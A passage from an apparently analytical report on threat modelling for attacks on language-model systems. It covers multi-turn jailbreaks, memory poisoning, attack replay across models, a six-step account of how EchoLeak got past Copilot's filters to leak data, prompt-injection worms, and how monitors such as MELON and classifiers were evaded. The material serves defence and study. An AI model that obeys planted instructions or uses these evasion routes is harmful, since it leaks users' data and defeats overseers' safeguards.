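The attacker gained about 15 points by both removing failures from view and remembering them. Removing them without remembering them did no better than remembering them while leaving them in view. These results come from GPT-4o and a small Llama 3 model, both now old, and one of the two task sets seems to have had only 15 tasks. They are better evidence that unequal memory helps the attacker than of how much it would help against a current model.

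The scores that guided the attack predicted success only roughly. A judge model rated each reply for risk from 0 to 100. On one of the two sets of tasks, getting above 20 made later success two to five times as likely, but further increases added little. Conversations that reached 80 or more without succeeding went on to succeed less often than those that peaked between 40 and 60. The program accepted only replies that beat its best score so far, so after a high score it could accept very few replies. An attacker who fixed that rule would probably do better, which is another reason not to treat 51% as an upper limit.

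An analyst who counts the conversation as defender memory should first check who supplies it. If the customer does, an attacker can control which earlier exchanges the defender sees. Novikova and colleagues suggest that the service keep its own record of refused and abandoned exchanges, where the customer's program can't delete it.

### A defence that remembers and misleads

*Stateful Cooperative Agents Safeguarding LLMs Against Evolving Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that uses a record of earlier turns to feed the attacker false information. Four agents share the record. One delays suspicious requests or answers them vaguely, another writes decoys that look helpful but contain nothing harmful, a third analyses the record for patterns, and the fourth chooses whether to watch, delay, mislead, refuse or escalate. A decoy disrupts the scoring step of the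 attacker's loop because a grader may mistake it for progress.

Li and colleagues report that, with their defence, multi-turn attacks succeeded 1.1% of the time on GPT-5, 2.6% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.0% on DeepSeek-V3. They also report an average reduction of 69% compared with five other defences. With the best of those five, the success rates were 3.0%, 2.8% and 6.8%, so only the GPT-5 result is a clear improvement.

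The test used 5,200 attack prompts that grew more evasive from turn to turn. They were written in advance, so they couldn't change in response to the decoys. An adaptive attacker might learn to recognise a decoy or check the answers some other way, and the test doesn't measure how well the defence would work against such an attacker.

Ordinary users got worse service because the system processed about 20% fewer requests and wrongly flagged 9% of harmless ones. If one message in 1,000 is hostile, that error rate produces about 90 false alarms for each real attack. A wrongly flagged user who gets a decoy may believe it, whereas after a refusal they would at least know that something went wrong. Decoys seem defensible only where a separate, much more reliable signal has already marked the conversation as an attack.

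### Four places where a defender can remember

The experiments above mostly concern memory within one conversation. A service can also keep records in three other places, each of which can link a different set of attempts.

| Place | What it can connect | How an attacker gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| Session | Messages in one conversation | Starts a new session, or deletes refusals if his program supplies the history |
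| Agent's stored memory | Sessions of one user | Plants false notes, or uses a copy with no notes |
| Account | Everything one customer sends | Spreads the attempts over several accounts |
| Provider | Similar activity by all customers | Varies the attempts so that they don't look alike |

Session memory and stored memory add text to the model's context, so they help only if the model draws the right conclusion from it. A separate program or a person can use account and provider records to act independently of the model, for instance by closing an account.

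Keeping a record for each account is a natural start for defending the public chatbot because the attacker is the customer, though the budget in the form gives him ten accounts. With the email assistant, the account belongs to the victim, so a record of her sessions may show that one sender keeps trying, but not that the same text has reached a thousand other mailboxes. Only the provider can see that and connect the live email with the attacker's practice attempts.

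*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a real attack that no single session would have revealed. Attackers used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty targets and split the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive work. Anthropic identified it by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

Brown and colleagues then built an attack of this type. Their coordinating model could not solve any of a set of hard hacking exercises alone, but it solved 37% to 40% of them by giving harmless-looking pieces to stronger models. A monitor that read one transcript at a time caught this attack only about a fifth as often as it caught earlier attacks.

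Their own monitor keeps a record across accounts. It gives each new request a suspicion score, converts the text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and groups it with similar earlier requests. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads the requests together. In simulated traffic, this caught the split-up attacks about 30% earlier than an ordinary monitor and added almost no delay to 99% of requests. The advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew.

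The same record works against repeated jailbreak attempts, since a search produces many similar texts. Sabolić and colleagues found that grouping similar queries reduced the success of Boundary Point Jailbreaking from 77% to 0% and of PAIR from 80% to 9%. It also blocked 3.5% of harmless queries, ten times as many as the classifier blocked alone. Attackers who redesigned their search to evade the grouping succeeded again.

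### When stored memory is poisoned

Stored memory can carry hostile text from one session into later ones. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agents' memory, a tool fetches a document or message containing the attacker's text. The memory system may write that text into its notes when the session ends. Before a later session, the memory system retrieves the notes that seem relevant to the user's new request.

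The attacker only has to control that first document and doesn't need access to the system prompt, the user's requests or the memory software. By the later session, his text appears among the assistant's own notes instead of in a stranger's email, so it has lost the context that might have made it suspicious. According to *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026), any store that lasts across sessions and doesn't keep the origin of its contents can accumulate an attack. An attacker could spread a jailbreak over more than 50 sessions, with one innocent-looking fragment in each.

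Companies already try to plant memories in AI assistants for advertising. Microsoft (2026) reported that businesses had hidden instructions in the "Summarize with AI" buttons on their web pages. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, and free tools for making them. These figures count attempts and don't show how many assistants stored the memory or changed their advice because of it.

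Getting an assistant to store false information can be very easy. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) used documents and web pages to plant false facts about the user, which could sit unused until a later conversation made them relevant. The assistants stored these facts up to 99.8% of the time with GPT-5.5 and 95% with Kimi-K2.6. These rates don't measure harm, which occurs only if the system later retrieves a stored fact and the model acts on it.

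*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) used simulated email tasks to measure separately whether models stored an injected instruction and whether they acted on it. Several Gemini and OpenAI models sent data to the attacker in all ten runs. Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models mostly stored a warning or nothing, although the comparison did not include Opus 5. Of six defences, only removing the memory-recall tool worked consistently, and models got round even that if they could search the same material another way.

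Removing memory also removes its benefits. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that saving a lot and retrieving it readily makes agents better at long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities. For the email assistant, a reasonable compromise is to label each note with its source message and prevent notes from strangers' messages from triggering any action.

The analyst should test any design with the tasks that users actually give it. Three models in *Injection-Execution Dissociation* leaked data when the later task was to send an email, but not when it was to draft one.

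## Work out how far one successful attack reaches

A poisoned note can go on working long after the session in which the attacker planted it, so a count of successful attempts doesn't measure the damage. The analyst also needs the attack's reach, which is everything the attacker can affect after one success. Asking whether one exploit exposes "the whole system" is too coarse, and the question becomes manageable when she splits it into five:

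1. Does the same input work again?
2. Does it work on other users and other copies of the system?
3. Does it work on other models?
4. What can the hijacked session read, change and send?
5. Can the attack spread to other agents?

### Replaying attacks that worked

Jain and colleagues measured how often a successful attack works a second time. They took 62 battles, out of 945, that the attacker had won under a conservative success check, and kept every input up to the winning one. They sent each sequence three times to each of the three models, with no attacker to adapt it. Every input went to a fresh session, and a trial ended at the first success.

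The sequences worked again in 125 of 186 trials (67%) against the model they had originally worked against, and in 44 of 372 trials (12%) against the other two models.

| Model the attack first beat | Replayed on Opus 4.6 | Replayed on GPT-5.4 | Replayed on Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 16 of 36 (44%) | 5 of 36 (14%) | 3 of 36 (8%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 of 36 (3%) | 25 of 36 (69%) | 26 of 36 (72%) |
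| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 114 (3%) | 6 of 114 (5%) | 84 of 114 (74%) |

Hardly any of these pairs have a transfer rate near the 12% average. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini about as often as on GPT-5.4 itself, and without transfers from GPT-5.4 to Gemini, the overall rate drops to 18 of 336, or 5%. Opus lost the fewest battles, but the attacks that beat it rarely worked on Gemini. The models' different weak points, such as the password for Opus and forged authority for Gemini, explain the results better than their overall strength does.

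The direction matters to anyone who adds a second vendor's model as a check on the first. Based on these figures, Gemini would be a poor check on GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 might be a good check on Gemini. This is only a rough guide because a checker has a different task from the model it checks, and the 72% comes from 12 attacks, with a 95% range of 47% to 94%.

Trials in the same-model test took about seven inputs on average, so the 67% figure isn't the success rate of a single text. A planted email that gets only one chance would probably succeed less often. However, these attackers were trying to beat one model, not to write text that works on several. Attackers in public competitions have produced such text.

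The replays used the same task and data as the original battles, so they show what would happen on an identical copy, but another customer's mailbox contains different mail. An analyst should still expect an attack to carry over between customers who use a product for the same kind of work, given Hofer and colleagues' results on rehearsed attacks.

One session can also harm other users if they share an agent. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* describes a test on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, manipulated the agent into changing prices and cancelling other customers' orders. By contrast, some wins in Jain and colleagues' support-ticket scenario reached only the attacker. When Jain and colleagues rescored their competition with stricter checks, one of which required the forbidden code to reach another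 customer, the attackers' wins fell from 3,439 to 2,526 out of 17,584 battles.

### Class breaks and monoculture

A class break is a flaw that lets an attacker who finds it compromise every system of the same kind. Schneier's January 2017 essay *Class Breaks* explains the idea with door locks. Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and opening one doesn't guarantee opening another of the same design. A design flaw in a hotel's electronic locks may let an attacker write software that makes one card to open every door. If he publishes the software, people without his skill can do it too.

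Schneier compares the two kinds of risk to those an insurer covers. Burglaries and fires strike a few houses in a neighbourhood each year, while a flood or an earthquake strikes all of them or none. He adds that class breaks, unlike floods, are the work of attackers who look for them and reuse them until someone fixes the flaw. A class break therefore probably becomes more likely as the number of copies rises, because attackers have more reason to spend time on a popular product.

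Unlike a copied key card, an attack text replayed against a language model doesn't work every time. But with a text that works two times in three, an attacker would still get into about 6,700 of 10,000 mailboxes on the first try.

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) applied the argument to whole societies. At the time, Microsoft Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States, and the report called this a monoculture, by analogy with a farm that grows a single crop. Worms such as Nimda and Slammer spread quickly because the next machine was likely to have the same vulnerabilities.

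For a threat modeller, the most useful part of the report is its distinction between redundancy and diversity. A spare machine protects against random faults, since two machines seldom fail on the same day by chance. It gives almost no protection against an attack that can reach both machines and exploits a flaw they share. Protecting against that requires a different kind of machine. The report's publisher was a trade association that had argued against Microsoft during the US antitrust case, so readers may want to discount its policy demands, but the distinction doesn't depend on them.

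Diversity can be hard to see from outside, because products with different names may run on the same model. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2025. To count independent systems, an analyst should count the underlying models.

### Ten thousand deployments

Suppose a product has 10,000 deployments, each with a 1% chance of a breach this year. On average, 100 will be breached, whether or not the breaches are independent. If they are independent, the number will almost always be between 70 and 130. If a single shared flaw is the only way in, there is a 99% chance that no deployment is breached and a 1% chance that all 10,000 are.

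Splitting the deployments equally between two models gives an intermediate result. The last row below assumes that when one model is compromised, the other is also compromised 12% of the time, a figure loosely based on the replay test.

| Arrangement | Average loss | Chance of any loss | Chance of losing all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 100 | Almost 100% | Practically zero |
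| One shared flaw | 100 | 1% | 1% |
| Two models, unrelated flaws | 100 | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Two models, 12% overlap | 100 | 1.88% | 0.12% |

Diversity leaves the average loss unchanged and nearly doubles the chance that something goes wrong, but it makes a complete loss far less likely. Even a 12% overlap in flaws removes much of that benefit, because a complete loss is then twelve times as likely as it would be if the flaws were unrelated.

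A company with one deployment may reasonably not care which row applies, because its own risk is 1% in all of them. The vendor, an insurer or a government should care a great deal, because an incident team that can handle 100 breaches over a year can't handle 10,000 in a week. Years without a breach are also little evidence of whether a shared flaw exists. Even with a 1% annual chance of a breach, ten years would pass without one about 90% of the time.

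### EchoLeak, link by link

EchoLeak was a shared flaw of this sort in Microsoft 365 Copilot, and an attacker could exploit it with one email. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' account. Ravia's employer sells protection against such attacks, but his technical description agrees with *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study based on public material.

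Copilot answers an employee's question by searching her mail, files, internal sites and chats, and adding relevant passages to the model's input. The attack had six steps.

1. **The filter.** Microsoft had a classifier that looked for planted instructions. The researchers worded theirs as a request to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI, and the classifier let the email through.
2. **The search.** The email did nothing until Copilot retrieved it. The researchers made it long, with sections on common office topics such as staff onboarding and leave, and repeated the instructions in each. A question on any of those topics could then bring the attack into the model's input.
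3. **The instruction.** It directed the model to pick out the most sensitive information in its input and build it into a web address on the attacker's server.
4. **The link.** Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but it recognised only the usual way of writing them. Its formatting language has a second notation, with the address on a separate line, and the filter missed it. The user would still have had to click.
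5. **The image.** Browsers load images automatically, so the researchers had the model write an image in place of the link. That removed the need for a click.
6. **The approved address.** Copilot's web page could load images only from a list of approved domains. One of them hosted a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address on request, so Teams contacted the attacker's server and delivered the data.

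A further instruction told the model not to mention the email. The user would have seen, at most, a broken image.

According to Ravia, the attack could take anything in the model's input, including the conversation so far, the documents Copilot had fetched, and details such as the user's name. That is much less than every file in the company. But the email would have stayed in the mailbox, where later questions could have triggered the attack again, and Ravia knew of no setting that would have let an administrator prevent it. Reddy and Gujral say that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024, so the number of customers in the invented example above is close to the real one.

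According to their timeline, Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft deployed a complete fix in May, before the public disclosure in June. ByteByteGo's claim that Microsoft fixed it within days doesn't match these dates. An advantage of a shared system is that Microsoft could apply the fix on its own servers and protect every customer without any action on their part.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Neither score reflects how many customers shared the flaw, so a severity score can't replace an analysis of reach.

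#### What would have stopped it

Breaking any of the first three links would have stopped the attack. Breaking the fifth or sixth would have stopped only the automatic leak, and the version that needed a click would still have worked. Reddy and Gujral tabulate which defence should stop which step. To stop the automatic leak, they name strict rules on where the page may load images from, a list of permitted addresses, and human approval of outside content. They ran no experiments, so the table is theoretical, although one sentence beside it mentions "our tests".

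The table also conflicts with the text on one important measure. According to the text, EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses mail from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects, but the table marks a similar restriction as failing against the automatic leak. The text is more convincing, because instructions in an email can't affect a model that never reads it.

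Microsoft had repaired a similar attack chain in July 2024. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes that flaw, found in Copilot in February 2024, in which a phishing email made the assistant search the inbox and hide what it found in a link. The attack needed the user to click the link. Six months after the repair, Aim Security had a version that needed no click. A repair near the end of the chain blocks one way of sending data out, and attackers can look for another.

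Other vendors' products had the same weakness. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also covers ShadowLeak, an attack that used hidden text in an email to make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent collect data from a Gmail inbox and send it out. The data left from the service's own computers, so the victim's browser and her company's monitoring might not have recorded it, and restrictions on her browser wouldn't have stopped it. The attack worked every time in the researchers' tests.

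The EchoLeak email would probably have failed against Deep Research because it exploited details of Microsoft's filters. But both products had what Willison (2025) calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to hostile text, and a way to send data out. He considered EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. To judge whether an attack works elsewhere, the analyst should therefore consider the system's design as well as the attack's exact text.

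### Attacks that copy themselves

Copilot couldn't send email on its own, so EchoLeak couldn't spread from one mailbox to the next. An agent that can send messages may pass the attacker's text to another agent, which may follow it and pass it on. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024) introduced the first such worm, Morris II, in a laboratory. According to TechRadar's *Researchers create AI "worms" able to spread between systems*, an email assistant used the poisoned message to write an automatic reply, which carried the text onward. In tests, the worm stole credit card details and social security numbers.

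On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed more recent examples from GPT-Red, which it calls its best automated attacker for safety testing. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade report, says OpenAI gave such an attacker the extra goal of making the target repeat the planted text where others could read it.

In the simplest case, a user asked an agent to answer an email from her personal trainer's assistant and book a session. The email contained instructions to reply in Spanish and to quote the whole message at the end, supposedly for a scheduling system. The agent did both, so its reply carried the same instructions to whatever read it next. In another case, a fake system warning in a dataset led the agent to delete the report it was writing and copy the attack into a file. A third attack led the agent through a series of messages in Slack, a workplace messaging service, until it forwarded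 the text.

GPT-5.4-mini was vulnerable in the email and file cases, and GPT-5.5 was vulnerable in the Slack case. OpenAI found no sign of such attacks in real incidents. In *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, Cross (2026) reports no effect outside simulated tool calls. OpenAI now trains future models to resist self-copying text. The examples show that an agent will copy an attack, which is the first requirement for a worm, but they don't show that a long chain of agents would keep copying it.

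*AgentWorm* (2026) describes a multi-step attack that spreads among agents in the OpenClaw ecosystem, and criticises Morris II for running only in toy environments. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports a worm that spreads between agent frameworks through stored files, with no human involved. The paper also argues that reading can be more dangerous than writing in these systems, presumably because hostile text takes effect when a model reads it.

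Whether a worm grows depends on how many new agents each hijacked agent hijacks on average. Suppose an email assistant sends the worm's text to 40 contacts who use the same product. If it works on 1% of them, each hijacked mailbox leads to 0.4 more, and an outbreak that starts in one mailbox reaches about 1.7 in total (1 divided by 1 − 0.4) before it dies out. At 5%, each mailbox leads to two more and the tenth round alone adds about a thousand, so a modest change in a model's resistance can determine whether an outbreak dies out or keeps growing.

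Diversity among assistants matters more here than in the table of 10,000 deployments. If half of the 40 contacts used an assistant that ignored the text, the 5% case would fall from two new mailboxes to one, the threshold below which an outbreak dies out.

### Mapping the reach of the email assistant

To map reach, the analyst assumes that an attack has succeeded and leaves its likelihood aside. The work then goes in this order:

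1. List everything in the hijacked session's input, everything its tools can fetch, and everything it can change or send.
2. Mark any item that opens something else, such as a password or a login code, and add what it opens to the list.
3. For each thing the session can write or send, note who or what reads it next. If another agent does, add that agent's permissions. Continue until nothing new appears.
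4. Count the users and copies that run on the same model with similar instructions.
5. Replay a working attack in fresh sessions, then in other accounts with different contents, then on any other model along the path.
6. For each path, estimate how soon someone would notice and stop it, and record what the operator could undo.

If she has no working attack, she can skip the replay and assume the attack text is repeatable until a test shows otherwise. Here is the result for the email assistant, in the form above.

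| Question | Answer for the email assistant | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Does the text work again? | Probably. The email stays in the mailbox, and any request for a summary may bring it back | Repeat the request in 20 fresh sessions |
| On other users and copies? | Probably on many customers, since all of them have the same product and similar tasks | Replay it in test mailboxes with different mail |
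| On other models? | Unknown. It matters if the vendor uses several models, or if contacts use other assistants | Replay it on each model, in the direction the attack would travel |
| What can the session touch? | The whole mailbox, drafts and saved notes; it can send to any address in the user's name | Compare the list with the permissions in the live configuration |
| Can it spread? | Yes, to any contact whose assistant reads incoming mail | Link test mailboxes and count how many each hijacked one adds |

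Step 2 adds more than the table shows, because many online services send password-reset links by email. An attacker who controls the assistant could request a reset at the user's cloud storage provider and have the assistant forward the link. Unless the provider requires a second proof of identity, the user's files there belong on the map too. The assistant's reach is therefore greater than Copilot's was in EchoLeak, although the attack begins the same way.

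The operator's list of things to undo should include the saved notes, because deleting the hostile email doesn't clean them.

The map for the public chatbot can be much shorter because a session can't change anything outside the conversation. An attack's reach depends almost entirely on whether the same jailbreak works for other questions and other people. A user who posts a working jailbreak on a forum gives it to everyone who reads the post, as with the hotel locks.

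### When one success is enough

Some successful attacks do no harm, however often they happen. If an attacker persuades a support agent to send him a forbidden code that he can't use for anything, the operator loses nothing. A manipulated draft is harmless if the user reads and deletes it. The trainer's email would have been merely annoying if it had changed only the language of the reply.

Other successes matter only if the attacker can repeat them. Suppose, for illustration, that a weapons project needs 30 correct answers that the attacker can't get elsewhere. If each answer takes 1,000 attempts on average, he needs 30,000 attempts, which is half the chatbot attacker's budget of 60,000. If safeguards raise the average to 10,000, he needs 300,000 attempts and runs out after about six answers. If nearly every attack fails on some of the 30 questions, those questions will account for most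 of the attempts, which also favours the defender.

Accuracy also matters. If each answer has a 90% chance of being right, all 30 are right only about 4% of the time, though the attacker can improve on this where he can check the answers.

A universal jailbreak, meaning one text that works with almost any question, removes most of this protection, because the attacker has to find it only once and can then use it for all 30 questions. For a chatbot, the analyst should therefore replay a successful jailbreak with different questions, since repeating the original question shows only that the attacker can get the same answer again.

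One successful attack can do harm that can't be undone. Nobody can take back a private file once a stranger has it, or restore a deleted file that has no backup. But a stolen password can be made useless if someone notices the theft and changes the password in time. A single chatbot answer may do irreversible harm if it gives a capable group the one step it was missing, so the expert who lists the information to withhold should mark such items.

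Which number the analyst takes from the curves of risk against attempts depends on whether one success is enough to cause the harm. If it is, she needs the chance of at least one success within the attempt budget, and the share of attempts that succeed hardly matters. If the attacker's project needs many answers, she needs the number of different questions he can get answered before his budget runs out.

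## Lower the chance that one attempt succeeds

All of these numbers improve when each attempt is less likely to work. Developers have five kinds of defence for this: instructions added to the prompt, training against attacks, filters, hidden test signals, and probes that read the model's internal activity. They often test these defences on a fixed list of known attacks, which shows how well a defence works against people who copy old attacks but very little about how well it works against an attacker who adapts.

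### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The clearest evidence of that gap is *The Attacker Moves Second*, which Nasr and colleagues published at USENIX Security in 2026. They attacked 12 published defences, covering every kind except probes. They tested eight on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, gave a search program up to 800 queries per scenario, and counted a scenario as broken if any query worked. They trained a model by reinforcement learning to attack the other four.

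| Kind | Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (Gemini 2.5 Pro alone) | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Added instructions | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Added instructions | Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Added instructions | RPO | – | 98% | – |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | – | 100% | – |
| Training | StruQ | – | 100% | – |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% | 73% |
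| Filter | PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Filter | Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| Filter | Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Filter | PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| Hidden test signal | MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| Hidden test signal | Data Sentinel | – | over 80% | – |

The AgentDojo rows use Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for MetaSecAlign, which is a retrained Llama 3.3 70B. Dashes mark defences that Nasr and colleagues tested on other benchmarks, so the adaptive column can't be used to rank the defences. The original papers for most of the 12 defences reported near-zero attack success.

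A fixed attack can make even an undefended model look safer than it is. AgentDojo's standard attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, but the search succeeded against the undefended model in 75% of scenarios. GPT-5 Mini was more resistant than Gemini with every defence, and Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate to 47%. Nasr and colleagues think a larger budget would raise it again.

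They also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On the 29 scenarios that both faced, the search succeeded in 69%, while the participants together succeeded in all 29. The best individual succeeded in 75%, and the other two people who tried all 29 did worse than the search. A single attacker is therefore less likely to succeed than the combined 100% rate suggests, but a public product faces many attackers.

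*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that in 2025 Zhan and colleagues tested eight published defences against indirect prompt injection, and that adaptive attacks succeeded against each of them more than half the time.

### How the defences work and why they fail

Spotlighting puts special markers around text to help the model tell trusted passages from untrusted ones. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model doesn't lose track of it. RPO uses an optimisation program to find protective wording. None of these blocks anything outright, and on Gemini they barely reduced usefulness, although Spotlighting cut the share of tasks Llama 3.3 70B completed from 57% to 39%. They fail when the attacker presents his task as a step the user's request requires, because stressing the request then does nothing to discredit the attack.

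Added instructions still help against less determined misuse. When Anthropic tested the model behind Claude Fable 5.1 on its own website, safety instructions in the system prompt improved its handling of harmful requests. The paragraph that Jain and colleagues added also cut attackers' successes by about a third. Instructions take little effort to add, so they are worth including, but an analyst shouldn't rely on them to stop an attacker who can practice beforehand.

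Developers can train the model itself by showing it attacks and rewarding it for refusing them or for sticking to the user's task. This adds no separate filter that could block a harmless request, though the model can learn to refuse too much. The weakness is that the training examples may not cover every kind of attack. Many of the attacks that beat StruQ and MetaSecAlign imitated system messages, and *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* also finds that training is brittle when the examples miss a strategy. In that paper's tests on the small model Qwen3-4B, the highest attack success rate, averaged across defences, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones.

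Nasr and colleagues report that, in image recognition, the only training that gave real robustness searched for new attacks as it went, and it protected only against the kinds of attack it searched for. Large developers can do a lot of this searching. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques for the gain, which is large enough to be hard to dismiss even though OpenAI ran the tests itself.

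The filters in the table are mostly small language models trained to separate ordinary prompts from known attacks. They are easy to install but can reduce how many ordinary tasks the agent completes. PIGuard stopped the most attacks, but with it the agent completed 39% of its ordinary tasks instead of 74%. Protect AI reduced task completion just as much and stopped far fewer attacks. Nasr and colleagues conclude that all the filters substantially harm usefulness, but their own figures don't quite support this, since PromptGuard lowered task completion by only two percentage points, though it also stopped almost no attacks.

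Many of the texts that got past the filters read like routine office notes. One presented deleting a file as company policy for rescheduling a meeting. A filter can't determine from the note alone whether the company has such a policy, and a filter strict enough to block it would also block many real notes.

A filter works much better when the text it must block can be specified exactly. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), attackers tried to make models reveal an embedded secret. A fixed, rule-based check on the output stopped every leak in 15,000 attacks, while none of the models could reliably keep the secret without help. Such a check works for a password or an internal code, but not for "anything private in the mailbox", which nobody can list in advance.

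Hidden test signals depend on keeping something secret from the attacker. Data Sentinel instructs a second model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and flags the text if the model fails. The successful attack didn't interfere with that test but redefined the task. For example, when a model was sorting reviews by sentiment, the attack told it to treat sentiment as evidence of spam. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless request to summarise, and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear in both runs. The search beat it 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B without using any information about the second run. An attacker who knew the design told the agent to behave differently when summarising, which raised the success rate to 95%. The defence requires a second run and wrongly blocks some work.

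### What the twelve failures leave open

Nasr and colleagues gave their search program advantages that a real attacker may lack. It could see a filter's confidence score, and nobody closed its account for sending repeated suspicious queries. They report that attacks also got past combined filters, but their figures are for one defence at a time, on models from 2025 or earlier. Of the 12 defences, only Google's Model Armor is a proprietary product. They also left out designs that fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because those designs block most of their attacks by construction.

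The defences did slow the attacker down. When the search broke Gemini, it typically needed 13 queries with no defence, 30 with Protect AI and 46 with PIGuard. That difference could protect a system whose attacker gets only 20 attempts. The email assistant's attacker has 5,000 rehearsals, so the extra queries won't protect her mailbox.

Production models at the time were also vulnerable. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where attack success rose from 4.7% after one attempt to 63.0% after 100. Opus 5 did far better in the July 2026 coding test, where attacks broke 13 of 40 scenarios after 200 attempts. An analyst can't use the paper by Nasr and colleagues to predict how a system released in late 2026 will do, but it does give her reason to disregard any near-zero figure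 that comes from fixed attacks.

### Classifiers that guard against jailbreaks

Anthropic's production safeguard is the most thoroughly documented. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original version, which used one classifier to check the user's input and another to check the model's output as it was generated. The developers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had language models generate training examples from it. They could cover a new threat by editing the list and generating more examples. Testers attacked the system for thousands of hours. It refused 0.38% of production traffic and required 23% more compute.

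*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around that design. In a reconstruction attack, the user splits a harmful question into pieces, hides them in something innocent, such as a computer program, and asks the model to reassemble it. In an obfuscation attack, the model answers in code words or riddles, which look harmless to a classifier that isn't given the question. These attacks also make the model perform worse. Two such attacks cut Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74% to 49% and 32%.

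Anthropic addressed this with an exchange classifier, which reads the output together with the input. It then reduced the computation the classifier needed, and paid outside testers up to $35,000 for a jailbreak that worked on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To count as high-risk, a jailbreak had to get the model to answer at least six of the eight with half the detail of an unguarded model.

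| System | Test queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Of these, answered all eight | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe plus exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

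Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the last system, and the one high-risk jailbreak took 30 hours to find. On the oldest system, the four jailbreaks that worked on every question took an average of 27 hours to find.

The drop in cost is certain, but the gain in robustness is less so. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks, so finding only one is encouraging but could be luck. The comparison is also imperfect because the systems guarded different models and Anthropic changed the rewards and half the questions. The zero for the two-stage system covers only the bounty programme, and experts outside it found universal jailbreaks for that system with substantial effort and automated tools.

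Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of the 2025 paper. Their own rebuilt version of the old design, at 0.073%, is a fairer baseline, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. Even 0.05% means one refusal in 2,000. If one message in 100,000 came from someone seeking help with a weapon, about 50 harmless users would be turned away for each hostile one. That seems acceptable for biological weapons, but it would be harder to defend for minor harms, where many more harmless requests resemble the forbidden ones.

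#### Probes

Before adding probes, Anthropic had cut the compute its exchange classifier needed by a factor of 5.4. It used newer models, more efficient software and a first classifier that needed little compute and sent only suspicious exchanges on to a better one. Probes then cut the system's compute by about another factor of eight. As a model processes each token, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds the results to get a score for how harmful the exchange looks. Because the model has already computed the activations, a probe needs roughly 20,000 times less arithmetic than even a small separate classifier. Anthropic's probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger it. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic on to the exchange classifier, and the system based its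 decision on a weighted average of the two scores.

On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak exchanges, a probe did almost as well as a separate classifier several times the size of the smallest one tested, and the two together did better than either alone. Their errors were more independent of each other than those of two separate classifiers, even though all had similar training data. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. The recorded attacks also could not adapt to the defense, so the human testing is better evidence for the combination. Probes need access to the model's activations, which a company that rents a model through an API normally lacks.

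### How long an expert needs

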